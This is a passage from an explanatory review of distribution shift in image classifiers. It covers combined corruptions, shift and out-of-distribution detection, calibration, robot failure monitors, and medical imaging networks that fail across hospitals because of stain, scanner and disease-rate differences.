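A network trained without misleading shortcuts might learn to handle each kind of damage separately and then cope with several at once. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, tested this with six changes: altered contrast, blur, random noise, inverted colours, a quarter turn and a swirl. They trained networks on clean pictures and on pictures with one change each, then tested them on pictures altered by 160 sequences of two to six changes. The order within a sequence matters because blurring a noisy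 picture gives a different result from adding noise to a blurred one. The networks had to recognise handwritten characters, the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and the faces of 388 people.

Accuracy was close to its ceiling with one change, fell with every further change, and was rarely better than chance with five or six. The networks did far better than chance on pairs of changes, so they could combine some of what they had learned. But the two approaches that used a single network for all the changes did not reach the ceiling on any pair, even pairs that lose no information, such as inverting the colours and rotating the picture.

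The results for two and three changes matter most for ordinary use. In the ten-factor example, 99% of pictures with more than one change have two or three, and only about six in 100,000 of all pictures have five or more. Mason and colleagues did not check whether people could still recognise pictures with five or six changes.

A common remedy is to train a network to represent a picture the same way however it is damaged, but this helped only slightly. In most of the experiments, networks whose internal responses stayed similar across single changes were no more accurate on combinations. Accuracy was higher in networks whose responses stayed similar under the combinations themselves, but training on single changes did not reliably produce that similarity.

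Mason and colleagues had more success with separate modules inside the network, each of which learned to undo one change. For a picture with blur and inverted colours, they switched on the module for each change. This gave the highest average accuracy in nearly every comparison, but someone has to tell the network which changes are present. The results also varied greatly between training runs, and the researchers chose the run shown in their main figures because it illustrated their findings well. In another run, the modular network did substantially worse on faces.

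The difficulty of a pair of shifts also depends on which shifts it combines. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) tested networks on pairs of shifts that had never occurred together in training. An ordinary network classified 50.3% of ImageNet images correctly under higher brightness and fog, but only 8.4% under lower contrast and fog. This may be because fog itself lowers contrast, so both changes destroy the same information.

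Robey and colleagues trained a separate program to imitate each shift, then ran the two programs in sequence to produce training pictures with both shifts. Training on these pictures raised accuracy to 58.8% for brightness with fog and 23.2% for contrast with fog. Examples of the individual shifts seem able to partly replace examples of the combination, if a developer knows which shifts to combine.

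### Choosing which combinations to collect

In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) trained networks to name both an object's category and its viewpoint, but showed them only some pairings of the two. They arranged their images in a grid with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint, and kept one cell from every row and column out of training. One dataset had photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, and another had 15,000 rendered images of five car models. In the later camera-search experiments, which Madan also led, no category appeared from an unfamiliar viewpoint.

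The researchers then trained networks on different numbers of the remaining cells, always with the same total number of images. Training on more cells substantially improved accuracy on the unseen pairings, even though each cell had fewer images. It also made the networks somewhat less accurate on the pairings they had trained on. A developer who judges training sets by in-distribution accuracy could therefore choose a less varied one and get a network that is less accurate on new pairings.

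Two separate networks, one for the category and one for the viewpoint, did much better on unseen pairings than a single network for both. On familiar pairings, the single network was as good or slightly better. To find out why, Madan and colleagues measured how specialised the networks' units were. A unit that is useful for recognising a car model should respond strongly to that model and weakly to others, and it should respond equally from every angle. For such a unit,

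specialisation = √(S × I)

where S = (a − b)/(a + b) compares the average response a to the preferred model with the average response b to the others, and I is 1 minus the difference between the strongest and weakest responses across viewpoints. If a unit's average response is 0.8 to its preferred model and 0.2 to the others, S is 0.6. If its response to the preferred model ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 across viewpoints, I is 0.8 and the unit's specialisation is 0.69.

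Specialisation rose as training covered more pairings, and it was higher in the separate networks. Accuracy on unseen pairings followed the same pattern, although that alone doesn't prove that specialised units caused the improvement.

### A guarantee for unseen combinations

In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) prove that under certain conditions a classifier can handle combinations it has never seen. Their running example is Waterbirds, a set of pictures of waterbirds or landbirds in front of water or land. Training might include every combination except waterbirds on land.

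The method assumes that each attribute contributes its own term, called an energy, to how well a picture x fits a combination z. A low energy means a good fit. For m attributes,

p(x | z) = exp(−[E₁(x, z₁) + … + Eₘ(x, zₘ)]) / Z(z)

where Z(z) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Because the energies add, a classifier can calculate the missing combination from the other three:

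E(waterbird, land) = E(landbird, land) − E(landbird, water) + E(waterbird, water)

Suppose that for one picture the energies are 1 for waterbird, 4 for landbird, 3 for water and 0.5 for land. The three combinations seen in training then have energies of 4.5 (landbird on land), 7 (landbird on water) and 4 (waterbird on water). The missing combination, waterbird on land, has an energy of 4.5 − 7 + 4 = 1.5, which matches 1 + 0.5. This is the lowest of the four energies, so waterbird on land fits the picture best. The full method also corrects for how common each combination was in training and estimates a new constant for the missing one.

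Mahajan and colleagues prove that the resulting probabilities are exactly right if four conditions hold:

1. The pictures really follow the additive formula, which stays the same in use.
2. The classifier has learned the familiar combinations perfectly.
3. It is possible to calculate every new combination from familiar ones in this way, with weights that add up to one.
4. The developer knows how often each combination occurs in use.

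They also show that the third condition is necessary. If training covers at least 2c(md + d log d) randomly chosen combinations of m attributes with d values each, it meets this condition with probability greater than 1 − 1/c. For ten attributes with five values each and a 90% chance, the formula gives about 1,160 of the 9.8 million combinations. This is only a rough estimate, because the proof requires a sufficiently large d and five may be too small. Real datasets also contain mostly the common combinations rather than a random sample.

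The researchers removed one combination at a time from the training data of existing datasets and averaged the results. Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the combination it handles worst.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | New method: average | New method: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.9% | 43.0% | 87.1% | 78.7% |
| CelebA (faces) | 85.8% | 39.0% | 91.1% | 81.8% |
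| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 68.4% | 7.5% | 74.3% | 58.7% |
| NICO++ (up to 360 combinations) | 85.0% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 40.3% |

Ordinary training does far worse on the worst combination than it does on average. The new method made a large difference on the first three datasets, but on NICO++, which has by far the most combinations, its five-point gain is about as large as the margin of error. A simpler correction for how common each combination was in training already reached 75.5% on the worst group in Waterbirds. Besides class labels, the new method needs labels for the background and other attributes, which most datasets don't have.

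### The Goldilocks Zone

Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, built combinations by adding one change after another to a scene. They were looking for pictures between two extremes: the tiny alterations of adversarial attacks and large shifts such as from photographs to sketches. Their program works as follows:

1. It starts from a plain caption, such as "a photo of a dragonfly".
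2. A language model writes ten variants. Each adds another object or creature, changes the look of the main object, or changes the setting.
3. A plausibility filter removes captions with high perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model.
4. An image generator draws one picture for each remaining caption, and an object detector rejects pictures in which it cannot find the main object.
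5. A classifier, usually a ResNet-50, processes the remaining pictures. The program selects the one with the highest loss, meaning the one where the classifier gave the right answer the least probability.
6. The caption of that picture becomes the starting point for the next round, which adds another change while keeping the earlier ones.

In one example, a dragonfly first appears in front of a blurred pond, then gains tiny orbiting planets, and finally sits on a porcelain teacup. The average accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers was 77% after the first round, 49.5% after the second and 24% after the third. Accuracy fell by no more than 1% on generated pictures with plain captions, so the use of artificial pictures does not by itself explain these results. Networks trained to resist attacks or cope with distortions did no better than ordinary ones. The 24% figure is less certain than the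 other two, because a second analysis with apparently the same generator and filter gives 31.6% for the third round.

The program selects for difficulty, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show how accurate networks would be after the same number of changes in ordinary use. Each new round builds on the picture that was hardest for ResNet-50, which is also one of the four classifiers in the average. The difficulty does carry over to other networks, since accuracy fell in the same way when Sivakumar and colleagues used five other classifiers to select the pictures.

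The changes are also unusual. The language model is instructed to propose edits that are "unusual yet physically plausible", and in later rounds to add something "highly distinct" to distract from the scene. The perplexity filter checks whether a caption reads naturally, which is a poor guide to how often anyone would photograph such a scene. For example, the caption with the orbiting planets passed. A picture with a hot-air balloon was often the hardest for each of six classifiers, and three further models were 11.9 points less accurate on those pictures than on other versions of the same scene. The difference was only 2.2 points for pictures set in a room, which is a much more common change.

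Some of the pictures do not contain the object the classifier is supposed to name. Seven people checked 699 generated pictures and agreed with the detector on 521. The detector wrongly rejected 99 and wrongly accepted 79. Sivakumar and colleagues describe its score of 84% as recall in one place and precision in another. About 13% of the accepted pictures lacked the object if the score is recall, and about 16% if it is precision.

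Selecting the hardest picture could make this problem worse, since a picture without a dragonfly is hard to label "dragonfly". In the first round, an average of about five pictures per original passed the checks. If each had an independent 16% chance of lacking the object, the program would have at least one such picture to choose from about 58% of the time.

Of the three kinds of change, adding another object or creature lowered accuracy the most. However, if a classifier answers "teacup" for a dragonfly on a teacup, the test counts an error even though the picture does contain a teacup. Shankar and colleagues avoided this problem on ImageNet by accepting any correct label, which would be a useful check here too.

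## Whether models and monitors notice the shift

Operators of a deployed network rarely have the correct answers to check its outputs against, so to catch failures before they do much harm, they have to look for signs of trouble in the inputs and outputs. Out-of-distribution detection examines one input at a time and flags any that looks too unusual to trust. Shift detection compares a batch of recent inputs with an older batch to find out whether the data as a whole have changed.

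### Detecting a change in a batch

Suppose a monitor records one number for each input, such as a picture's brightness, and compares the average of n new inputs with the average of n old ones. If the number has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times as large as that chance variation. Solving for n gives

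n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Detecting a difference of σ takes 16 inputs per group, and detecting one of 0.1σ takes about 1,570, so a shift one-tenth as large needs about a hundred times as much data.

The share of inputs affected matters just as much. If a tenth of the inputs move by σ and the rest don't change, the average moves by only 0.1σ, so the monitor again needs about 1,570 inputs per group. In the invented example from the first section, one input in 10,000 was extreme. Even if each of those lay 10σ from the average, they would move it by only 0.001σ, and the test would need nearly 16 million inputs per group. A check on single inputs would find such outliers at once, so it suits rare, large shifts, while batch tests suit common ones.

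Each image consists of thousands of numbers, so a monitor has to condense it first. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of doing this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The best overall used the outputs of an ordinary classifier. For each of the ten classes, a statistical test compares the probabilities the classifier gives to new images with those it gives to old ones. The monitor raises an alarm if any of the ten differences is too large to be chance, after correcting for the ten comparisons.

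| Shift | Detected with 100 images | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| A tenth of images affected | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| Half affected | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| All affected | 64% | 84% | 86% |
| Fewer images of one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Medium rotation, movement and zoom | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| The last two together | 93% | 100% | 100% |

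Combined shifts tend to lower accuracy more than single ones, but here they are also the easiest to detect. The comparison is inexact because the combined shift always altered half of the images, while the figures for rotation, movement and zoom alone are averages across tests that altered a tenth, half or all of them. The "large" group also includes two combined shifts, without which its detection rate with 100 images would be about 67%.

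Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reran this protocol with tests on the pixels. Their two more sensitive tests typically detected the change with 200 images when every image was rotated, moved or zoomed, and with 500 images when half were. No test typically detected the change at any sample size tried when only a tenth of the images were altered. Adversarial attacks were the hardest to detect. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the pixel tests detected them at most 7% of the time, whereas the classifier-output test in the original study detected them 83% of the time across both datasets. An attack barely changes the pixels but is designed to change the classifier's output, so detection depends on what the monitor measures as well as how much data it has.

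### Harmless changes and hidden damage

A shift that a monitor detects may do no damage. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects from one half of a full turn and tested it on views from the other half. Their tests clearly detected the shift, but the classifier performed no worse. They even found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had assumed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, a difference that people can hardly see and that did not harm the classifier either.

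A shift can also lower accuracy and still be hard to detect. Every model Recht and colleagues tested was less accurate on their new CIFAR-10 pictures than on the old ones, but their best network for telling the two sets apart barely beat guessing. At the error rates used above, confirming that it beat guessing at all would take about 2,000 pictures, as many as the whole new test set contains.

An operator can detect such damage much sooner with labels. The sample-size formula, applied to right and wrong answers, gives about 230 labelled pictures from each set to detect the VGG-15 network's 8-point drop in accuracy. To reduce the labelling needed, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell new data from old. A person labels the examples it most confidently classifies as new, and the operator checks how often the original network is right about them. In their experiments,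 a good estimate of accuracy required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the new inputs. But the method picks the most unusual examples, so it could overstate how much accuracy has dropped on the rest.

False alarms are a serious problem in large commercial datasets. Pullu and colleagues took a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, added an artificial label to each row and then changed some of the labels. In scenarios that changed about 5% to 10% of labels, their best test raised an alarm for 80.4% of affected batches and 3.2% of unaffected ones. When fewer than 0.6% of labels changed, the test was unreliable, even with about 2.75 million rows per batch. Three other tests raised alarms for at least 98% of the unaffected batches. One of them was reacting to columns that resembled identification numbers, which differed between batches even when no labels had been changed.

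### Flagging a single strange input

An image classifier gives each class a probability, and the simplest detector flags an input when the highest probability falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more strange inputs but also flags more ordinary ones. The usual measure of a detector, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), covers all possible thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen strange input as stranger than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

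Researchers distinguish between near and far out-of-distribution inputs. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used set of tests, near inputs belong to new classes but resemble the training data in style, while far inputs also have an obviously different style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, small photographs of other objects are near and handwritten digits are far. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) extended the tests to ImageNet in *OpenOOD v1.5*. ImageNet's classes are too varied for the same division, so they grouped its test collections by how hard they were to detect, which makes near inputs harder to detect than far ones by definition.

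| Classes the network was trained on | Detector | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Highest probability | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Highest probability | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet | Highest probability | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet | ASH, with AugMix training | 82.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | InterNeg | 82.2% | 96.7% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where content and style determine which inputs count as near or far, the simple detector did about as well on near inputs as on far ones. The evidence that near inputs are much harder comes mainly from ImageNet, and some of it is circular.

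Still, progress on the difficult ImageNet collections has been slow. ASH, which adjusts a network's internal responses, was the best near detector in the 2023 tests when combined with AugMix training. InterNeg, from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), uses CLIP to compare a picture with the known class names and with a list of unrelated words. It needs no training on ImageNet, but its near score is practically the same as that of ASH with AugMix. With its threshold set to sort 95% of one group correctly, InterNeg gets 65% of the other group wrong for near inputs and 17% for far ones. Some tests leave little room for improvement on far inputs. A detector based on a multimodal language model, described in *Vision Also You Need* (2026), averaged 99.56%.

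A detector's high score can also depend on having learned from images like the ones it is tested on. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, studied detectors that learn from examples of out-of-distribution images. When the test images came from the same collection as its examples, one detector scored 98.9% with ImageNet networks and 94.5% with CIFAR-100 networks. When the collection was new, it scored 91.7% and 74.7%. A formula that used no such examples scored 89.1% and 80.8%, so with CIFAR-100 networks, the detector that learned from examples was worse than the formula at detecting new kinds of images.

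Lee and Kang explain the loss geometrically. A simple detector of this type learns a direction that leads from ordinary images towards the strange ones in its examples. If a new collection lies in another direction, the detector loses separation equal to

‖Δ‖(1 − cos θ)

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance from the average ordinary image to the average image in the new collection, measured relative to the spread of the data, and θ is the angle between the two directions. For detectors that can tell which classes an image resembles, cos θ averaged 0.42, so they lost 58% of the possible separation. For detectors that use only the pattern of distances to the classes, without knowing which distance belongs to which class, it averaged 0.91 and the loss was 9%. Rare extremes are the inputs for which developers are least likely to have examples, so test scores from familiar collections are a weak guarantee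 against them.

In all these tests, the strange images belong to classes the network never learned, so any label it gives them is wrong. Under most of the mild shifts in earlier sections, the right answer is still a known class. Zhang and colleagues also mixed ordinary ImageNet pictures with corrupted pictures, artistic renditions and ImageNetV2 pictures. They counted it as a mistake if a detector flagged any of them, reasoning that a blurry picture of a dog still shows a dog. Under this rule, the near score of the simple detector fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most detectors lost more than ten points.

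The benchmark may understate how useful the detectors are. The underlying ResNet-50 labelled only 54% of the mixed pictures correctly, compared with 76% of the ordinary ones. If the network calls a blurry dog a cat, an operator would want a warning, but the benchmark counts that warning as an error. To prevent failures, a detector has to find the inputs that the network gets wrong, whether or not they are new.

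### Confidence under increasing severity

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its predictions with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions by confidence. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues showed that networks' estimates of their own uncertainty get worse under dataset shift, though later work has found exceptions.

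Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones on corrupted ImageNet pictures. The older ones became increasingly overconfident as the corruption grew more severe. The newer ones were underconfident on ordinary pictures. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 9.4 points, mostly because its confidence was too low. As severity rose, the newer classifiers' accuracy fell faster than their confidence, so the gap between the two shrank. On ImageNetV2, calibration error likewise fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer classifiers and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

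Developers often correct a network's confidence with temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. On ordinary pictures, this cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 9.4 points to 1.6. Such corrections still helped at severities 1 and 2, but they could increase the error at severities 4 and 5. For the EVA network, temperature scaling added 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 at severity 5.

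A network's underconfidence can keep it from becoming overconfident under a shift. Suppose a network is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%, and a severe shift lowers its accuracy by 15 points and its confidence by 6. Both are then 71%. If a developer had first raised its average confidence to 86% to match its accuracy, the same shift would leave it 80% confident and 71% accurate.

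A well-calibrated network can still make some errors with high confidence. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network is 97% confident about 90 of 100 mildly shifted inputs and 60% confident about the other 10. On average, it makes 2.7 errors on the high-confidence inputs and 4 on the low-confidence ones, so an operator who reviews only the low-confidence inputs would miss about 40% of the errors. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) points out that temperature scaling cannot solve this kind of problem, because it changes how probability is spread but adds no information about which answers are wrong.

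Extreme inputs can produce confident errors too, so an input that a person would see is unusable may trigger no warning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 networks for satellite images under increasing cloud cover. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the networks remained so confident that a rule for withholding doubtful answers withheld almost none. None of the corrections tested fully restored calibration under shift.

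### Warnings from robots

A monitor has more evidence to check on a robot, because the robot's actions should have predictable results. Many robot programs send a series of movements and do not process a new camera image until the series ends, so an object can slip from the gripper while the arm keeps moving. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added a second model that predicts what the camera should show if the movements go as planned. When the images keep differing from the prediction, the monitor raises an alarm and the robot replans its remaining movements. The researchers tested this in simulated kitchens by pushing objects, displacing joints and moving things during a task.

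| Severity of disturbance | Detected in time | Recoverable | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 71.2% | 90.4% | 50.1% |
| Medium | 78.3% | 74.2% | 47.8% |
| Heavy | 82.0% | 42.1% | 34.2% |

The monitor detected heavy disturbances more easily, even though it had not trained on any, but fewer than half could still be corrected. The order of the first two columns might not hold for disturbances of the camera image, such as the clouds in the satellite study, which also degrade the monitor's input.

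Liu and colleagues sorted undisturbed runs by how uncertain the robot's program was when it chose its movements, and about 74% of the failures came from runs with low uncertainty. Those runs failed 24% of the time, compared with 29% for runs with high uncertainty, so the program's uncertainty was a weak predictor of failure. (The researchers had selected the runs to include many failures, so these are not everyday rates.) The monitor was a better predictor, as the 34% of runs it rated risky contained 65% of the failures.

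The monitor did better because it took into account what the robot was trying to do. With false alarms held to about 5% of successful runs, it detected 77.9% of disturbances in time. A version that checked only for unexpected changes in the images, ignoring the robot's movements, detected 48.6%. Such changes are a poor sign of a disturbance because a working robot constantly changes its surroundings.

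Training the monitor on harmless changes reduced its false alarms. It interrupted 6.5% of runs that had a slight camera movement, a brief obstruction, a different background or a small displacement that corrected itself, compared with 14.8% without this training. Its detection rate for real disturbances fell only from 79.0% to 77.9%.

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) looked for signs of coming failure in the internal responses of a network that controls a robot. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle lowered the robot's success rate in simulation from 57% to 17%. A simple classifier, trained on the network's responses to recognise the last steps before a failure, reached an AUROC of 97.2% in runs with the rectangle, but only 68.9% when the image was shifted horizontally or vertically instead. It also gave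 an average of 3.32 warnings per run with normal images, though some may have been justified, since the robot often failed under normal conditions too. The 97.2% is probably inflated, because the test runs used the same tasks and starting positions as the training runs.

### What a person can still prevent

When a monitor flags an input, an operator can pass it to a person, stop the machine or switch to a simpler system, but a failure that raises no alarm gives the operator no chance to respond. If failures on extreme inputs are easier to detect than failures under mild shifts, and people can act on the alarms, then with monitoring a larger share of the remaining harm should come from ordinary inputs.

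The invented figures from the first section can show how much this matters. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of failures on extreme inputs and 20% of other failures. The middle column below assumes that every alarm prevents the failure. The last column assumes that alarms prevent 42% of flagged failures on extreme inputs and 90% of other flagged failures, the rates at which the simulated robots could still recover.

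| Kind of input | Harm without a monitor | Every alarm prevents the failure | Only some alarms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 7,200 | 7,380 |
| Mildly shifted | 4,995 | 3,996 | 4,096 |
| Extreme | 60,000 | 6,000 | 37,320 |
| Extreme inputs' share of harm | 81% | 35% | 76% |

With perfect intervention, routine and mildly shifted inputs cause most of the remaining harm. With the robots' recovery rates, extreme inputs still cause three quarters of the remaining harm, even though the monitor detects nearly all of those failures. If the model is instead highly confident on extreme inputs, as in the satellite study, the improvement from perfect intervention disappears too.

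If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the inputs that the network gets right, someone also has to deal with about 49,000 false alarms per million inputs, on top of about 2,850 correct ones. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be for a failure on an extreme input. The operator could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would probably start by missing failures on the mildly shifted inputs that look most like ordinary ones.

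## Medical imaging moved to another hospital

When a hospital installs a network trained on another hospital's images, almost every image the network processes differs slightly from its training images. The laboratory may stain tissue differently, the scanners may come from another manufacturer, and the patients may be older or sicker. The shift is therefore common, and it is mild by human standards because most of these images look normal to a doctor.

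### Tumours in tissue slides

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in real use, such as from one set of wildlife cameras to another. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, tests whether a network can detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The network receives a 96-by-96-pixel image of tissue and predicts whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. The dataset has about 450,000 images, taken from 50 slides on which pathologists outlined the tumours by hand. Ten slides come from each of five Dutch hospitals. Half the images contain tumour, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

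The training data came from three hospitals. The researchers used a fourth to choose the settings and decide when to stop training, and kept the fifth for the final test because its slides looked the most distinctive. They then trained the same kind of network ten times, changing only the random starting point.

| Source of the test squares | Slides | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across ten runs |
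|---|---|---|---|
| The three training hospitals | 30 | 93.2% | 5.2 points |
| Fourth hospital | 10 | 84.9% | 3.1 points |
| Fifth hospital | 10 | 70.3% | 6.4 points |

The error rate rose from 6.8% at the training hospitals to 29.7% at the fifth. Some of this gap comes from the design of the test. The 6.8% was measured on squares from the same slides as the training squares, which probably made them easier, and the fifth hospital was not typical because it was chosen for its unusual slides.

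The fifth hospital's slides might also have been harder to read. To check, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training data and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so adding one slide eliminated about 41% of the errors. The network could learn to read these slides, but its original training data had not included any like them.

The standard deviation between runs was about twice as large at the fifth hospital as at the fourth. This spread makes it hard to choose a network, because some of the ten did well at the fifth hospital but their scores at the other four did not reliably show which ones. Three training methods meant to make networks less dependent on where data come from did not help, and their average accuracies at the fifth hospital ranged from 59.5% to 68.4%.

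Koh and colleagues selected datasets for their large drops in performance. They also list real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, such as changes in the category or year of product reviews. WILDS can therefore show how much an ordinary change of source can reduce performance, but not how often such changes reduce it.

### Staining and scanners

Tissue is nearly colourless under a microscope, so laboratories usually dye it with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The shades depend on the dyes, the procedure and the scanner. In the sample images from *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), tissue from one Camelyon hospital is clearly more purple than the same kind of tissue from another.

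Pathologists can allow for the overall tint of a slide and look at the shapes and arrangement of the cells. A network learns whatever colour patterns go with tumours in its training data. Tumours often have crowded nuclei, which stain purple, so a purple shade may be a useful clue at the training hospitals. At a hospital that uses a stronger purple stain, healthy tissue would also have that shade, and the network could mistake it for a tumour.

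One remedy is stain augmentation, which randomly changes the colours of training images so that the network cannot rely on a particular shade. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which this closed the accuracy gap on a related version of the same slides. But according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), changing the colours does not imitate differences in a scanner's optics, resolution or compression, and it may suppress colours that matter for the diagnosis.

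Many pathology tools now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a huge collection of slides and then adapted to many tasks. These models are still affected by which hospital a slide came from, as well as by the disease. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten and found that their robustness varied widely. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), an image's medical centre could be predicted from the internal features of all but one of the models, with 93% to 99% accuracy. The models' classification errors were also linked to similarities between images from the same centre.

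A robustness index measures which has more influence on a model's features, the tissue or the centre. For each image, researchers find the other images that the model represents most similarly, then count two kinds of neighbour. SO is the number with the same tissue class from another centre, and OS is the number with another class from the same centre. The index is

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

With 80 neighbours of the first kind and 20 of the second, the index is 0.8. A value of 1 would mean that the centre never outweighs the tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also cites Kömen and colleagues, who scored 20 foundation models and found values from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. Standardising the colours and then statistically correcting the features for each centre did not eliminate the drops in performance between centres.

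*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes a newer remedy called SPECTRA. It uses a public collection of tissue samples that other researchers had prepared with 13 staining procedures and scanned on seven scanners, giving 91 versions of each location. The training works as follows:

1. The program picks two combinations of stain and scanner, and 900 locations in the tissue.
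2. For each location, the model has to find the matching image among the 900 from the other combination.
3. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the model cannot find the match by colour or sharpness alone and has to use the tissue itself.

SPECTRA raised the robustness index of all seven foundation models tested. The lowest index rose from 0.470 to 0.836 and the highest from 0.861 to 0.909. These figures somewhat overstate the gains, because the researchers used the same index to choose which version of each model to keep. When they classified images by their nearest neighbours, accuracy on the datasets behind the index changed by at most half a percentage point. But all seven models improved on a separate set of 38 cancer classification tasks. By late 2026 researchers could greatly reduce the influence of stain and scanner on these models, though a higher index did not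 always mean better diagnoses.

### Recognising the hospital

A network can fail at a new hospital because different stains change how the images look, or because it has learned how common a disease is at each hospital in its training data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) found evidence of the second cause in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

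The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and tested all three on images from patients not in the training data. The results below are AUROCs. Here, the AUROC is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without it.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Mount Sinai | Both together | Indiana |
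|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75.0% | 69.5% | 77.3% | 72.5% |
| Mount Sinai | 71.7% | 80.2% | 86.2% | 75.6% |
| Both | 73.3% | 80.5% | 93.1% | 81.5% |

The network trained on images from both hospitals scored 93.1% on the combined test images, but only 73.3% and 80.5% on each hospital's images separately. Much of its success on the combined images therefore came from ranking Mount Sinai patients as more likely to be ill than NIH patients, which doesn't help identify who is ill within either hospital.

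A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 86.1% on the same images. If a is the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai and b the share of the other cases that do, the rule's AUROC is

AUROC = (1 + a − b) / 2

In the test data, a was about 92% and b about 20%, which gives 86%.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place on patients to show left and right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates,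 so even a network trained and used at one hospital can learn to predict pneumonia from where the X-ray was taken.

### How a disease rate raises the score

A network that uses the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis can become more accurate in one place and much less accurate in another. In an invented example, Hospital A X-rays 1,000 patients, 90% of whom have pneumonia, and Hospital B X-rays 1,000, 10% of whom have it. A shadow is visible in the lungs of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without. A network that uses only the shadow is right 80% of the time in both hospitals.

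A second network also recognises the hospital, and training leads it to the most accurate answer in each case:

1. At hospital A, 260 patients have no shadow, but 180 of them have pneumonia. The best answer is "pneumonia" for everyone, which is right 900 times.
2. At hospital B, 260 patients have a shadow, but only 80 of them have pneumonia. The best answer is "healthy" for everyone, which is also right 900 times.
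3. The second network's accuracy is 90%, ten points higher than the first network's, although its answers no longer depend on the lungs at all.

Suppose hospital C now uses both networks, and 100 of its 1,000 patients have pneumonia. If its images look like those from A, the second network labels every patient as having pneumonia and is right 10% of the time. If they look like those from B, it is right 90% of the time but misses all 100 patients with pneumonia. The first network is right 80% of the time in either case and finds 80 of the 100.

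Zech and colleagues tested the idea on real X-rays. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUROC on both hospitals | AUROC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
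| 9% | 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
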